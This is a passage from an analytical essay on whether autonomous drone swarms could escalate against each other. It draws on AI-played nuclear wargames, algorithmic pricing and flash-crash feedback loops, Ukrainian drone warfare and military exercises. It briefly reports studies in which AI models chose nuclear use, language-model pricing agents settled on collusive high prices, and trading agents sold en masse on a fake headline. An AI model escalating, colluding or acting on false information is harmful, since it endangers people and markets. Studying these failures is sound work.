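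The limit on autonomy required a person to approve each action a machine proposed. It made races less frequent, but A lost more of those that remained because the competition shifted from quality to numbers. A also tended to lose when its systems needed more operators than B's, which is how the model represents stricter standards of human control. Wilmes and van Waas suggest that A might then have to reconsider its standards.

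If they are right, a slow race could help create the fast loop that Altmann and Sauer fear, because governments would remove the people who might have stopped a battle. But the model includes the cost of training and employing operators and none of the benefits of human control. It has no fighting, so operators never get a chance to prevent an accident.

### Escalation from the rules of the game

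How researchers set up a game can also determine whether it escalates. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The game did not include swarms. In the first version, each player chose its own goals, and the countries avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. In the second, one country, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

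League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so their result is only suggestive. They contrast it with work by Kenneth Payne, who found tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of his simulations. Payne's players had fixed goals and picked their moves from a menu, while League and Dawson's wrote their own moves. Either difference could explain the different results.

Another problem is that games give human players a strong bias toward action. Someone who has set aside a day to play may not want to spend it waiting. Both problems could have affected RAND's game, in which China opened by announcing that it would impose its will on the region. If that announcement came from the scenario and not from the players, some of the escalation was in place before any machine made a decision.

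Of these studies, only RAND's links escalation to machine speed during the game, and misunderstanding and human choice explain the moves at least as well. The loop in the TNO model is far too slow for speed to cause the escalation, and the designers decided in advance that each country would respond to the other by buying weapons. In League and Dawson's game, the important change was apparently a single instruction.

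Researchers could test RAND's conclusion by playing the same crisis many times with different teams. In half the games, the umpire would announce the machines' reactions after they had happened. In the other half, the machines would choose the same reactions, but the players could cancel them before they took effect. If escalation were about as common in both halves, speed would not be the main cause. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes crisis games that already used a randomised design to study how players handle uncertainty about a rival's AI.

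The difficulty is that researchers would need nearly 200 games to distinguish reliably between an escalation rate of 60 percent and one of 40 percent. AI players could finish that many in hours, but League and Dawson point out that every copy of a model has the same biases, so repeating the game would not remove them. The umpire would also still have to guess what two swarms would do to each other, unless the players had real drones and could use them as they chose.

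## Rival algorithms in markets

Market records show how rival programs react to one another, so researchers don't have to guess as a wargame umpire does. Competing firms write their trading and pricing programs in secret, as two militaries would, and many act faster than a person can. Scharre, like Altmann and Sauer, therefore uses market failures as evidence of what two swarms might do.

### The $23 million textbook

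In April 2011 Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for at least $1.7 million each. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the prices for about a week and explained them in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

Each seller's software calculated its price from the other's. About once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price at 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook, probably to undercut it slightly. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guesses that bordeebook had no copy and would have had to buy one to fill an order.

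If profnath charges *p*, bordeebook charges 1.270589*p*, and profnath's next price is

0.9983 × 1.270589 × *p* ≈ 1.268*p*

The price therefore rose by about 27 percent a day, which takes it from $135 to $23.7 million in about 51 days. The price grows without limit if the product is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The same rule applies to the threats *a* and *b* that two swarms might exchange.

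Neither rule is dangerous alone. Against a competitor who always charged $100, profnath would charge $99.83 and bordeebook would charge $127.06, and neither price would change again. Two sellers with profnath's rule would slowly drive the price down. But against profnath, any markup above about 0.17 percent would have made both prices keep rising, so neither seller could have found the danger by checking only its own rule.

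The loop was closed, but it was slow and easy to forecast. Either seller had hours each day to step in, but neither was paying attention. Without seeing either program, Eisen worked out both multipliers from public prices and could predict the next price to five significant digits. He and his colleagues began to think of ways to exploit this.

### Four and a half minutes in May 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling, partly because of worries about Greek debt. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces a summary of the investigation by two US regulators. At 2:32 p.m. a large fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis are contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier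 sale of that size had taken the company more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes.

High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, bought many of the first contracts and soon began to sell them. They traded with one another when other buyers became scarce. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program sold faster as volume rose, although much of that volume was the same contracts being resold. In *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash*, the economist Donald Marron (2010) identifies this loop as the central part of the official account.

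By a rough calculation, the selling could keep growing on its own only if each contract the program sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, because 9 percent of 11.1 is 1. If each sale led to only five, the program's rate of selling would have risen by about 80 percent through feedback and then leveled off.

The E-mini fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, and the Dow Jones index lost about 1,000 points. At 2:45:28 the exchange's computer paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover soon afterwards. Meanwhile, a second crisis hit individual shares. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent and recovered within four minutes. By about 3 p.m. most prices were back to normal.

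The regulators concluded that a large automated sale can trigger extreme price movements, especially if the selling program ignores the price. They also found that the interaction between such programs and other trading algorithms can quickly leave a market without willing buyers.

### Why experts still disagree

In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identified the buyer and seller in every E-mini trade. They found that high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. These traders and slower intermediaries together never held a net position of more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. The high-frequency programs ran as they did on ordinary days, much as each army in Bracken's account of 1914 followed its normal plan.

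The US government also blamed Navinder Sarao, a British trader who placed large orders he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. According to Fortune's *‘Flash Crash’ Trader Pleads Guilty to Fraud* (2016), he admitted charges that he had contributed to the crash. When he was sentenced to a year's home detention, the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) said only that his trades "may have contributed" to it.

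Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They examined every E-mini order to the millisecond and found that orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They consider the official explanation sufficient, but they also found that some trade reports reached the market up to 90 seconds late. These delays may have scared buyers away or may only have been a symptom of the rapid trading.

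Bart Yueshen, who studied the crash with Albert Menkveld, describes another warning sign in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash*. He writes that prices for the same shares drifted apart between exchanges before the crash, and that the true cause is still not understood.

Aldrich and colleagues explain that the argument is hard to settle because analysts have the orders but not the programs that sent them, so they can't rerun the afternoon without Sarao or without the big sale. Investigators of a swarm battle would probably have less evidence, since each side would keep its software secret and much of the rest might be destroyed.

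### Crashes that last less than a second

Traders had about 13 minutes between the start of the big sale and the pause. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for events too fast for any person to interrupt. They counted a crash or spike if a share price moved at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8 percent in total, within 1.5 seconds. They found 18,520 of these in price data from 2006 to 2011.

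These events followed a different statistical pattern when they lasted less than about a second, and the researchers infer that only machines were setting prices at that speed. They explain the sudden jumps with a model in which fast programs have to be simple, which leaves fewer possible strategies than programs. Many programs therefore happen to use the same strategy and buy or sell together.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, offer a less dramatic explanation. They found 526 such events among 100 heavily traded shares in 2014 and 1,461 among a similar group in 2021. The gap between buying and selling prices usually widened before an event, a sign that few orders were waiting, and the biggest single jump often came after very little trading. In their view, traders cancel orders, leaving a range of prices with no waiting orders, and a single order from any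 source then makes the price jump across that range. If so, most of these events happen too fast for people to react but don't come from programs reacting to one another. They did not have full records of the waiting orders and do not rule out other causes.

Their counts also show that a long record gives only limited help with forecasting. Nobody could have predicted a particular event, but in 2014 each share had one about every 48 trading days on average. A forecast for 2021 based on that rate would have been far too low, because there were nearly three times as many events. Almost a third of the 2021 total came from one share, American Airlines, on one day during a buying frenzy.

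### Newer pricing and trading programs

Programs that react to each other can also settle into steady prices. For *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) asked people to write pricing rules, which then competed in pairs for 50 rounds. Each rule specified a starting price from 2 to 10 and how to respond to winning or losing the last sale. The researchers found 67,068 distinct rules and calculated the expected profits for every pairing, almost 4.5 billion of them. Some pairs held a steady price, high or low, and others cycled. Chance decided which seller moved first and who made the sale when prices were equal, so even someone who knew both rules could predict some results only as probabilities. When language models wrote the rules, the models that reasoned step by step ended up with much higher prices than people did, often because they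 copied the rival's price instead of undercutting it.

*Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports a similar effect at German petrol stations. Margins rose 28 percent in local markets with two competitors when both adopted pricing software, but prices did not change when a station with no competitor adopted it. This is good evidence that the effect came from the pair. The paper adds that researchers still dispute how serious the problem is in other markets.

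In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three share-trading language models a fake headline about an investigation into a company. Two sold in every case and the third in 77 percent of cases, and they nearly always sold the whole holding. The researchers then simulated a market with hundreds of agents that made the same choices. With 400 agents, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. These agents would have sold even if they had never reacted to each other, because they all read the same false news. Scharre has a similar worry about weapons that share a flaw.

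In another test the agents did form a loop. They sold when prices fell, which made prices fall further, and 400 of them deepened a crash from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. Each agent decided only once every four minutes, so the loop didn't depend on superhuman speed.

### What stopped the loops

Eisen concludes that the Amazon loop stopped because "somebody ultimately noticed". On 19 April, the day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's software soon lowered its price to $134.97 in response.

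In the flash crash, a circuit breaker paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues explain that the exchange's software does this when a chain of automatic orders would push the price outside a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. Traders could still place, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction then set a new price. The pause gave buyers a chance to return and programs a chance to reset. Aldrich and colleagues are not sure that it caused the recovery, because the market also began to label the late trade reports as late at around that time.

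The market-wide circuit breakers were not triggered that day. Many trading firms' own automatic pauses made the second crisis worse. Each pause protected the firm that used it, but so many firms stopped buying at once that some shares had no real buyers left. CME Group (2010), which runs the E-mini's exchange, later urged regulators to require the same price limits everywhere. Regulators introduced a five-minute pause for any major share whose price moved by 10 percent within five minutes.

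Safeguards built into the individual agents worked better in Wang and Saxena's simulation. The trading pause that US exchanges now use did not start in any of the 300 runs with the fake headline, but order freezes and loss limits in the agents, outside the language model, prevented the harm. The result probably differs from 2010 because the simulated agents were selling while other traders stood ready to buy. In 2010, many of the firms that paused were the buyers the market needed.

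### Brakes for opposing swarms

Two enemies have no exchange above them, so a brake has to rest on an agreement or work when only one side uses it.

The simplest agreement would keep swarms apart. If two groups of the Zephyrs flown at Camp Roberts cruised toward each other at 18 metres per second each, the gap between them would shrink by 36 metres every second. They would have to stay about 2.2 kilometres apart to give supervisors one minute before the groups met. For drones that fly at 50 metres per second, the distance would be 6 kilometres. Governments could also keep swarms away from nuclear bases, where a false alarm would be most dangerous. Radar can check whether swarms keep their distance, though it may miss small drones flying low.

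An incidents agreement would set rules for the encounters that still occur. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on such rules for their navies, including a ban on simulated attacks on each other's ships. A version for autonomous systems might add a standard signal to back off and a duty to explain accidents quickly. Shugart's proposed rules for American and Chinese uncrewed craft are a step toward such an agreement. Software would need the rules to specify exact distances and speeds, because it can't rely on a captain's judgment of whether an approach is threatening.

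Each side can also build fail-safes on its own. If profnath's software had refused to charge more than $200, bordeebook's price would have stopped at about $254, even though bordeebook had no limit of its own. A swarm's software could similarly refuse to send more than ten drones toward a threat without a person's approval. That limit will also stop the enemy's response from growing if the enemy's swarm is only reacting, but it will leave the defenders short of drones if the enemy is carrying out a planned attack.

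Shugart's point about verification applies to these limits too, because a government can't easily check when a rival's drones would shoot, and an update could change that overnight.

Pausing can also lose a battle. Suppose ten drones fight ten equal ones, and each destroys an enemy every 30 seconds on average. If one side holds its fire for five seconds, the length of the E-mini pause, it loses between one and two drones. By Lanchester's square law, it then loses the battle, and five or six enemy drones survive. An enemy could also use behavioral hacking, triggering the pause with a feigned attack, much as a spoofer misleads trading programs with fake orders.

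### Where markets and battles differ

In 2010 the exchange could halt trading for everyone at once, so no trader lost by stopping first. Traders also want their opponents to survive, because they need someone to trade with. Two competing shops both gain from high prices, which may explain why pricing programs so often settle on high prices. The two sides operating opposing swarms share at most an interest in avoiding a wider war, and their software will not serve that interest unless someone has programmed it to.

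When traders leave a falling market, they make the fall worse. A swarm that leaves a standoff has the opposite effect unless the other swarm gives chase, because the other swarm then has less to react to.

Two programs can raise a price for as long as they keep multiplying it, but a swarm has a fixed number of drones. If each side had 100 drones and a side's losses doubled every second, starting from one drone, that side would have none left within seven seconds. The loop would then end without anyone stopping it, unless reinforcements, missiles or piloted aircraft joined in.

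After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Governments can replace lost drones, but they can't undo a strike on a crewed ship or a command post.

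## Evidence from combat and field exercises

As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a fight between two autonomous swarms in war. Ukraine is the most likely place for one, because both armies there use drones in huge numbers and are working on swarm software. Artem Veselov writes in *Drone Swarms* (2026), a commentary for the Ukrainian site Militarnyi, that neither side has reached autonomous swarm warfare at scale, though both are moving toward it.

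This evidence consists only of one commentator's judgement and a lack of reports. Armies keep new software secret, and if two groups of three drones fought at night, soldiers below might not realise what they had seen. A battle between hundreds of drones on each side would be much harder to hide. We can therefore be fairly confident that no large swarm battle has happened, but less confident about small ones.

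In the known cases, at most one side used a swarm. New Scientist reported in 2021 that Israel had used a drone swarm in Gaza to find and attack Hamas fighters, who had no swarm.

A clash in Ukraine came closer to a fight between machines. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reports that Russian drones defeated Ukraine's 28 armed ground robots. But a robot with no soldier beside it may still have a driver several kilometres away. The clash shows that machines can do the fighting on both sides, but it isn't evidence that software directed them.

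### Massed drones

Russia's long-range Shahed raids are the attacks people most often call swarms. Shaheds are propeller-driven drones of Iranian design that crash into their targets. Veselov describes how Russia launches hundreds at a time, mixes in decoys and varies routes and altitudes so that defenders run short of time and ammunition. Each drone generally follows a preplanned route, and Veselov knows of no public evidence that Shaheds divide up targets in flight or reorganise after losses.

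During such a raid, influence runs almost entirely from the drones to the defenders. Apart from the losses, a pre-programmed raid would look the same whatever the defenders did, so it is much like the recording in the replay test for a closed loop.

The feedback happens between raids, when Russian planners can see which drones got through and choose new routes. This takes hours at least, and people make the decisions. It could become faster. Veselov notes that some Russian decoys may already relay communications during a raid, and drones that can pass messages are closer to being able to change plans together.

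Near the front line, soldiers mostly fly small first-person-view (FPV) drones. Each drone's pilot watches through its camera and steers it into a target. During the attack, the pilot and the target form a closed loop. A truck driver swerves, the pilot corrects, and the driver swerves again. Each exchange takes about as long as a human reaction. Launching 50 FPV drones with 50 pilots creates many of these small loops at once, but the drones react to one another only if their pilots do.

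Coordination can also come from planning. Ukraine prepared for 18 months before attacking Russian bomber bases with 117 FPV drones in Operation Spiderweb in 2025. Veselov credits the plan rather than any collective intelligence among the drones.

### Small groups that divide the work

Ukrainian units provide the best-documented use of real swarm software in the war, with the program Styx, made by the company Swarmer. An operator sets the mission and the target area. The drones can then divide reconnaissance and strike roles, adjust their routes and respond to losses without a separate command for each step.

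In September 2025, The Wall Street Journal described a typical attack in which one drone scouted while two others carried small bombs and autonomously coordinated when to release them. An officer told the paper that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times, and that a mission needed three people instead of nine. Units had flown up to eight drones together, and Swarmer had tested 25. Veselov calls these numbers technologically significant but far short of hundreds of drones across a large battlefield.

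Fink and Westlake (2026), in *NATO Drones*, describe an operator who confirms the target and makes the final decision to attack. They report that Swarmer's software has supported over 100,000 combat missions since April 2024, or more than 100 a day. They develop such systems, so they have a commercial interest in the number. The number isn't limited to swarm attacks, because the same software can help a single drone navigate when the enemy jams its satellite signal. It also doesn't measure success, which would require knowing how many targets the drones hit and how many the same crews would have hit without the software.

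A group that reassigns tasks after losing a drone is reacting to the enemy. If the enemy then changes its fire in response, the two sides form a feedback loop. The group's software may react in well under a second, but an enemy soldier with a gun or a jammer needs seconds or minutes. Altmann and Sauer acknowledged this limit when they said their mechanism needs autonomous weapons on both sides.

If Russia fielded similar groups, the two sides' drones would not necessarily form one system. Bomb-carrying drones look for targets on the ground, and two such groups could cross the same field at night without detecting each other. To form one system, they would also need sensors that detect enemy drones and rules for responding to them.

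Leaving the final decision to an operator gives the system some slack, but only while the radio link works. Fink and Westlake warn that once communications begin to fail, there may be little chance to correct poor intelligence. A group of drones allowed to continue after losing contact is therefore more tightly coupled under heavy jamming than when there is little jamming, even though its software is the same.

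### Drones that hunt drones

Ukraine also sends small, fast drones to ram or blow up Russian ones. Typically, radar gives the crew a direction, a pilot flies the interceptor by video, and on some models software steers the last part of the approach. Most of these fights are between one interceptor and one attacker, with no coordination on either side.

The interceptor's pilot has little time because both aircraft are fast. A Shahed cruises at about 180 kilometres an hour, or 50 metres per second. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour, or 83 metres per second, would catch it from two kilometres behind in about a minute. If the two approached head-on from the same distance, they would meet in 15 seconds.

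If the attacker has a jet engine and flies at 450 kilometres an hour, or 125 metres per second, the interceptor cannot catch it from behind. The interceptor has to start in front, and from two kilometres away its pilot has about 10 seconds and probably one attempt.

There is no closed loop if the attacker keeps to its route, however fast the fight is. An attacker that detected the interceptor and dodged would close the loop, and the contest could then end in seconds, like the simulated chases that Gavin and Bronz measured.

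According to *Nu leder Ryssland drönarkriget med 3 000 jetdrönare i månaden* (Gullström, 2026), a Swedish article on Russia's jet drones, Ukraine used to shoot down over 90 percent of all Russian drones. That figure covers the country's whole air defence, which uses missiles and guns as well as interceptors. It does not give the odds of success for a single interceptor, which would be needed to forecast a drone-against-drone fight.

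### The loop that takes months

The clearest closed loop in the war is between the two sides' workshops and factories. One side introduces a weapon, the other develops a countermeasure, and the first side changes the weapon in response.

Russia's jet-powered drones are a recent example. Russia launched 2,800 of them in August 2026, or about 90 a day, and Gullström reports that it was producing 3,000 a month. By his account, Russia took the lead in the air war over Ukraine within two months, although Ukraine had been stopping more than nine drones in ten. Faster engines could make such a difference because interceptors built to chase propeller-driven drones may be too slow to catch jet-powered ones.

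One move took two months to have its effect, but the full cycle also includes Ukraine's response. ArmyInform (2026), a Ukrainian military news agency, reports that Russia needs two to three months to adopt Ukrainian drone innovations and tactics, though this is hard for outsiders to check. If Ukraine takes as long to respond, a full cycle takes four to six months.

Jamming has produced a similar exchange. Both sides jam the radio link between pilot and drone, and one answer is to control the drone through an optical fibre that unwinds behind it, which a radio jammer cannot block. *Speed and Risk* (2026), an article on adaptation in Ukraine, describes a technician in central Ukraine whose workshop used the hollow core of the fibre spool for electronics, and who said the Russians filled it with explosives.

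The other main answer to jamming is autonomy, which lets the drone finish its mission without a signal or a pilot. Fibre instead keeps the pilot connected all the way to the target. Whether this arms race leads to the fast loop that Altmann and Sauer fear may therefore depend partly on whether cables snag or run out.

People have plenty of time to intervene in a loop that takes months, but it is still hard to forecast. An analyst who relied on the earlier 90 percent interception rate would have been badly wrong about August. The loop resembles the long war of repeated retraining in the learning models more than a single battle, although engineers here are also changing the weapons, which those models do not include.

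*Ukraine's Drone War* (Kasapoğlu, 2026) uses the phrase "machine-speed adaptive hyperwar", which combines two processes that run at different speeds. AI can find a target or choose a drone for an attack in moments. A new engine or control system takes longer because it still has to be designed, produced and delivered. Most of the evidence for adaptation in Ukraine is of this slower kind.

### The American brigade and the Ukrainian pilots

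In April and May 2026, Ukrainian drone crews fought a US armoured brigade in Combined Resolve, an exercise at Hohenfels in Germany. The Wall Street Journal reported in August that the drones had won, and *Ukrainian drones outperform US forces in Germany exercise* (Gökmen, 2026) summarises its account. About 3,500 American personnel took part, mostly from the 3rd Armored Brigade Combat Team of the 1st Cavalry Division. Ukraine's 412th Regiment, known as Nemesis, reinforced the unit that plays the enemy at Hohenfels. Its reconnaissance drones found the American vehicles, and its bomber and FPV drones then attacked them.

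The drones used no live explosives. The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, 2026), citing the Journal's report, says a drone only had to hover over a vehicle or come within a set distance for a referee to count the vehicle as destroyed. Euromaidan Press's *Ukraine’s drones crushed a US armored brigade in a war game* reports that the crews knocked out units so quickly that the organisers had to revive the units to keep the exercise going.

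The most detailed figures come from the brigade's commander and six of his officers. *Combined Resolve 26-07* (Dimitratos, 2026), a Greek report on their account, gives losses of 70 percent of personnel and equipment in the first 72 hours and more than 750 engagements over ten days. But *InfoBRICS* (Life.ru, 2026), a Russian item citing the US Army journal Military Review, gives 70 percent as the share of the brigade's early losses that came from drones and the artillery they guided. By that measure, a brigade that lost 300 of its 1,000 vehicles, 210 of them to drones and drone-guided artillery, would also yield a figure of 70 percent, though it had lost only 30 percent of its vehicles. Life.ru is a weak source, repeating another outlet's summary, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on the claim that the brigade lost 70 percent of its personnel and equipment.

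Capt. Allan Watson, who commanded one of the brigade's companies, disputes the Journal's description of the exercise as a "drubbing". In *My unit took on Ukraine's 'Nemesis' drone hunters* (Watson, 2026), he recalls that reconnaissance drones were already overhead as his vehicles entered the 14-by-27-kilometre training area through its only gate. His company lacked the counter-drone equipment he would have wanted. According to the Phoenix account, brigades with newer equipment and tactics had done much better in similar exercises.

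Dimitratos reports that after the first three days the brigade dispersed and hid its forces, used its radios less, and switched off a system that tracks friendly units by satellite. It also set up jammers that protected areas up to two kilometres in radius. Its losses fell over the next seven days.

That cycle of adaptation took days, but the drop is hard to interpret. According to Phoenix, the Ukrainians changed sides partway through to help the Americans practise drone attacks, so some of the improvement may have come from facing fewer Ukrainian drones.

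None of this tests a swarm against a swarm. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drone regiment ‘decimates’ 3,500-strong U.S. armored brigade combat team* describes human operators flying drones against soldiers in armoured vehicles. Each side watched and responded to the other, which closed the loop, but people made the responses. The reported 750 engagements in ten days average one every 19 minutes, though the fighting must have been far more intense at times. The brigade lost because it was easy to see and hard to protect, not because machines reacted to each other faster than people could follow.

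The result does show how fast familiarity with an opponent can matter. The brigade had met the Ukrainians before the exercise, learned about their combat experience and looked at their equipment, yet it still had to change its habits under attack. Two opposing swarms would have no such contact beforehand, and their software might not be able to adapt at all unless someone had programmed it to.

### Other trials in 2026

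A similar mismatch appeared in Sweden in May. Kyiv Independent's *Meet Ukrainian drone team that demolished NATO forces in war game* describes how 15 Ukrainian soldiers played the enemy in Aurora 26, an exercise with troops from Sweden and 11 other countries. Pilots flew the Ukrainian team's drones too, and one of them compared a tank firing at a small quadcopter to "trying to kill a fly with a machine gun".

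American and British soldiers have also tested their drones and counter-drone systems on each other. In the U.S. Army's *FlyTrap 5.0*, a transcript of a press discussion, Sgt. 1st Class Tyler Harrington explains that the two sides fought for set periods and then met to discuss what had worked. This format would be useful for swarms, because each side's engineers could see how their own rules had affected the other side's.

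Militaries are giving individual drones more freedom. In September a Swedish drone chose a target and bombed it, but only within a map that people had drawn (Amir, 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*). In November the US Army combined coordinated drone strikes with uncrewed ground vehicles and existing missiles in a live-fire demonstration in Germany (Singsit, 2026, *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany*). These trials show parts of what a swarm battle would need, but organised contests such as those at Camp Roberts are still better evidence of how two swarms behave together.

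### When a fighter and a Patriot reacted to each other

A real case of two weapon systems triggering each other dates from the Iraq War. On 24 March 2003, an American F-16 was flying to a mission near Baghdad when the radar of an American Patriot battery south of Najaf locked on to it. The F-16 carried missiles that home in on radar signals and equipment that detects a radar lock. Its pilot mistook the Patriot for an Iraqi air-defence site and fired. The missile damaged the radar, but nobody was hurt.

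Once it had made the wrong identification, each system worked roughly as designed. The radar followed what looked like a threat, and the aircraft warned its pilot that something was preparing to shoot. The warning was accurate, but its meaning depended on who owned the radar. The swarms Altmann and Sauer describe face the same problem when a defensive move looks like the start of an attack.

The exchange ended after one round because the missile hit the radar whose lock had caused the launch. A person was still in the loop, since the pilot chose to fire, but this did not prevent the mistake. He had seconds to decide, and waiting could have killed him if the radar had been Iraqi.

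If software replaced the pilot in the same encounter, the decision would take a fraction of a second, but the missile, at 700 metres per second, would still need nearly half a minute to cover 20 kilometres. A supervisor might notice the launch in that time and still be unable to call the missile back. Human control therefore depends on the time before an irreversible action, which can be much shorter than a full round of the loop.

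Another Patriot battery had misidentified the British Tornado only a day earlier, and some F-16s carried missiles specifically to attack radars that threatened them. An analyst who knew both facts could have predicted that an F-16 might eventually fire on a Patriot battery, though not when. With two hostile swarms, however, one government would know about the faulty identification and the other would know about the rule for shooting back.
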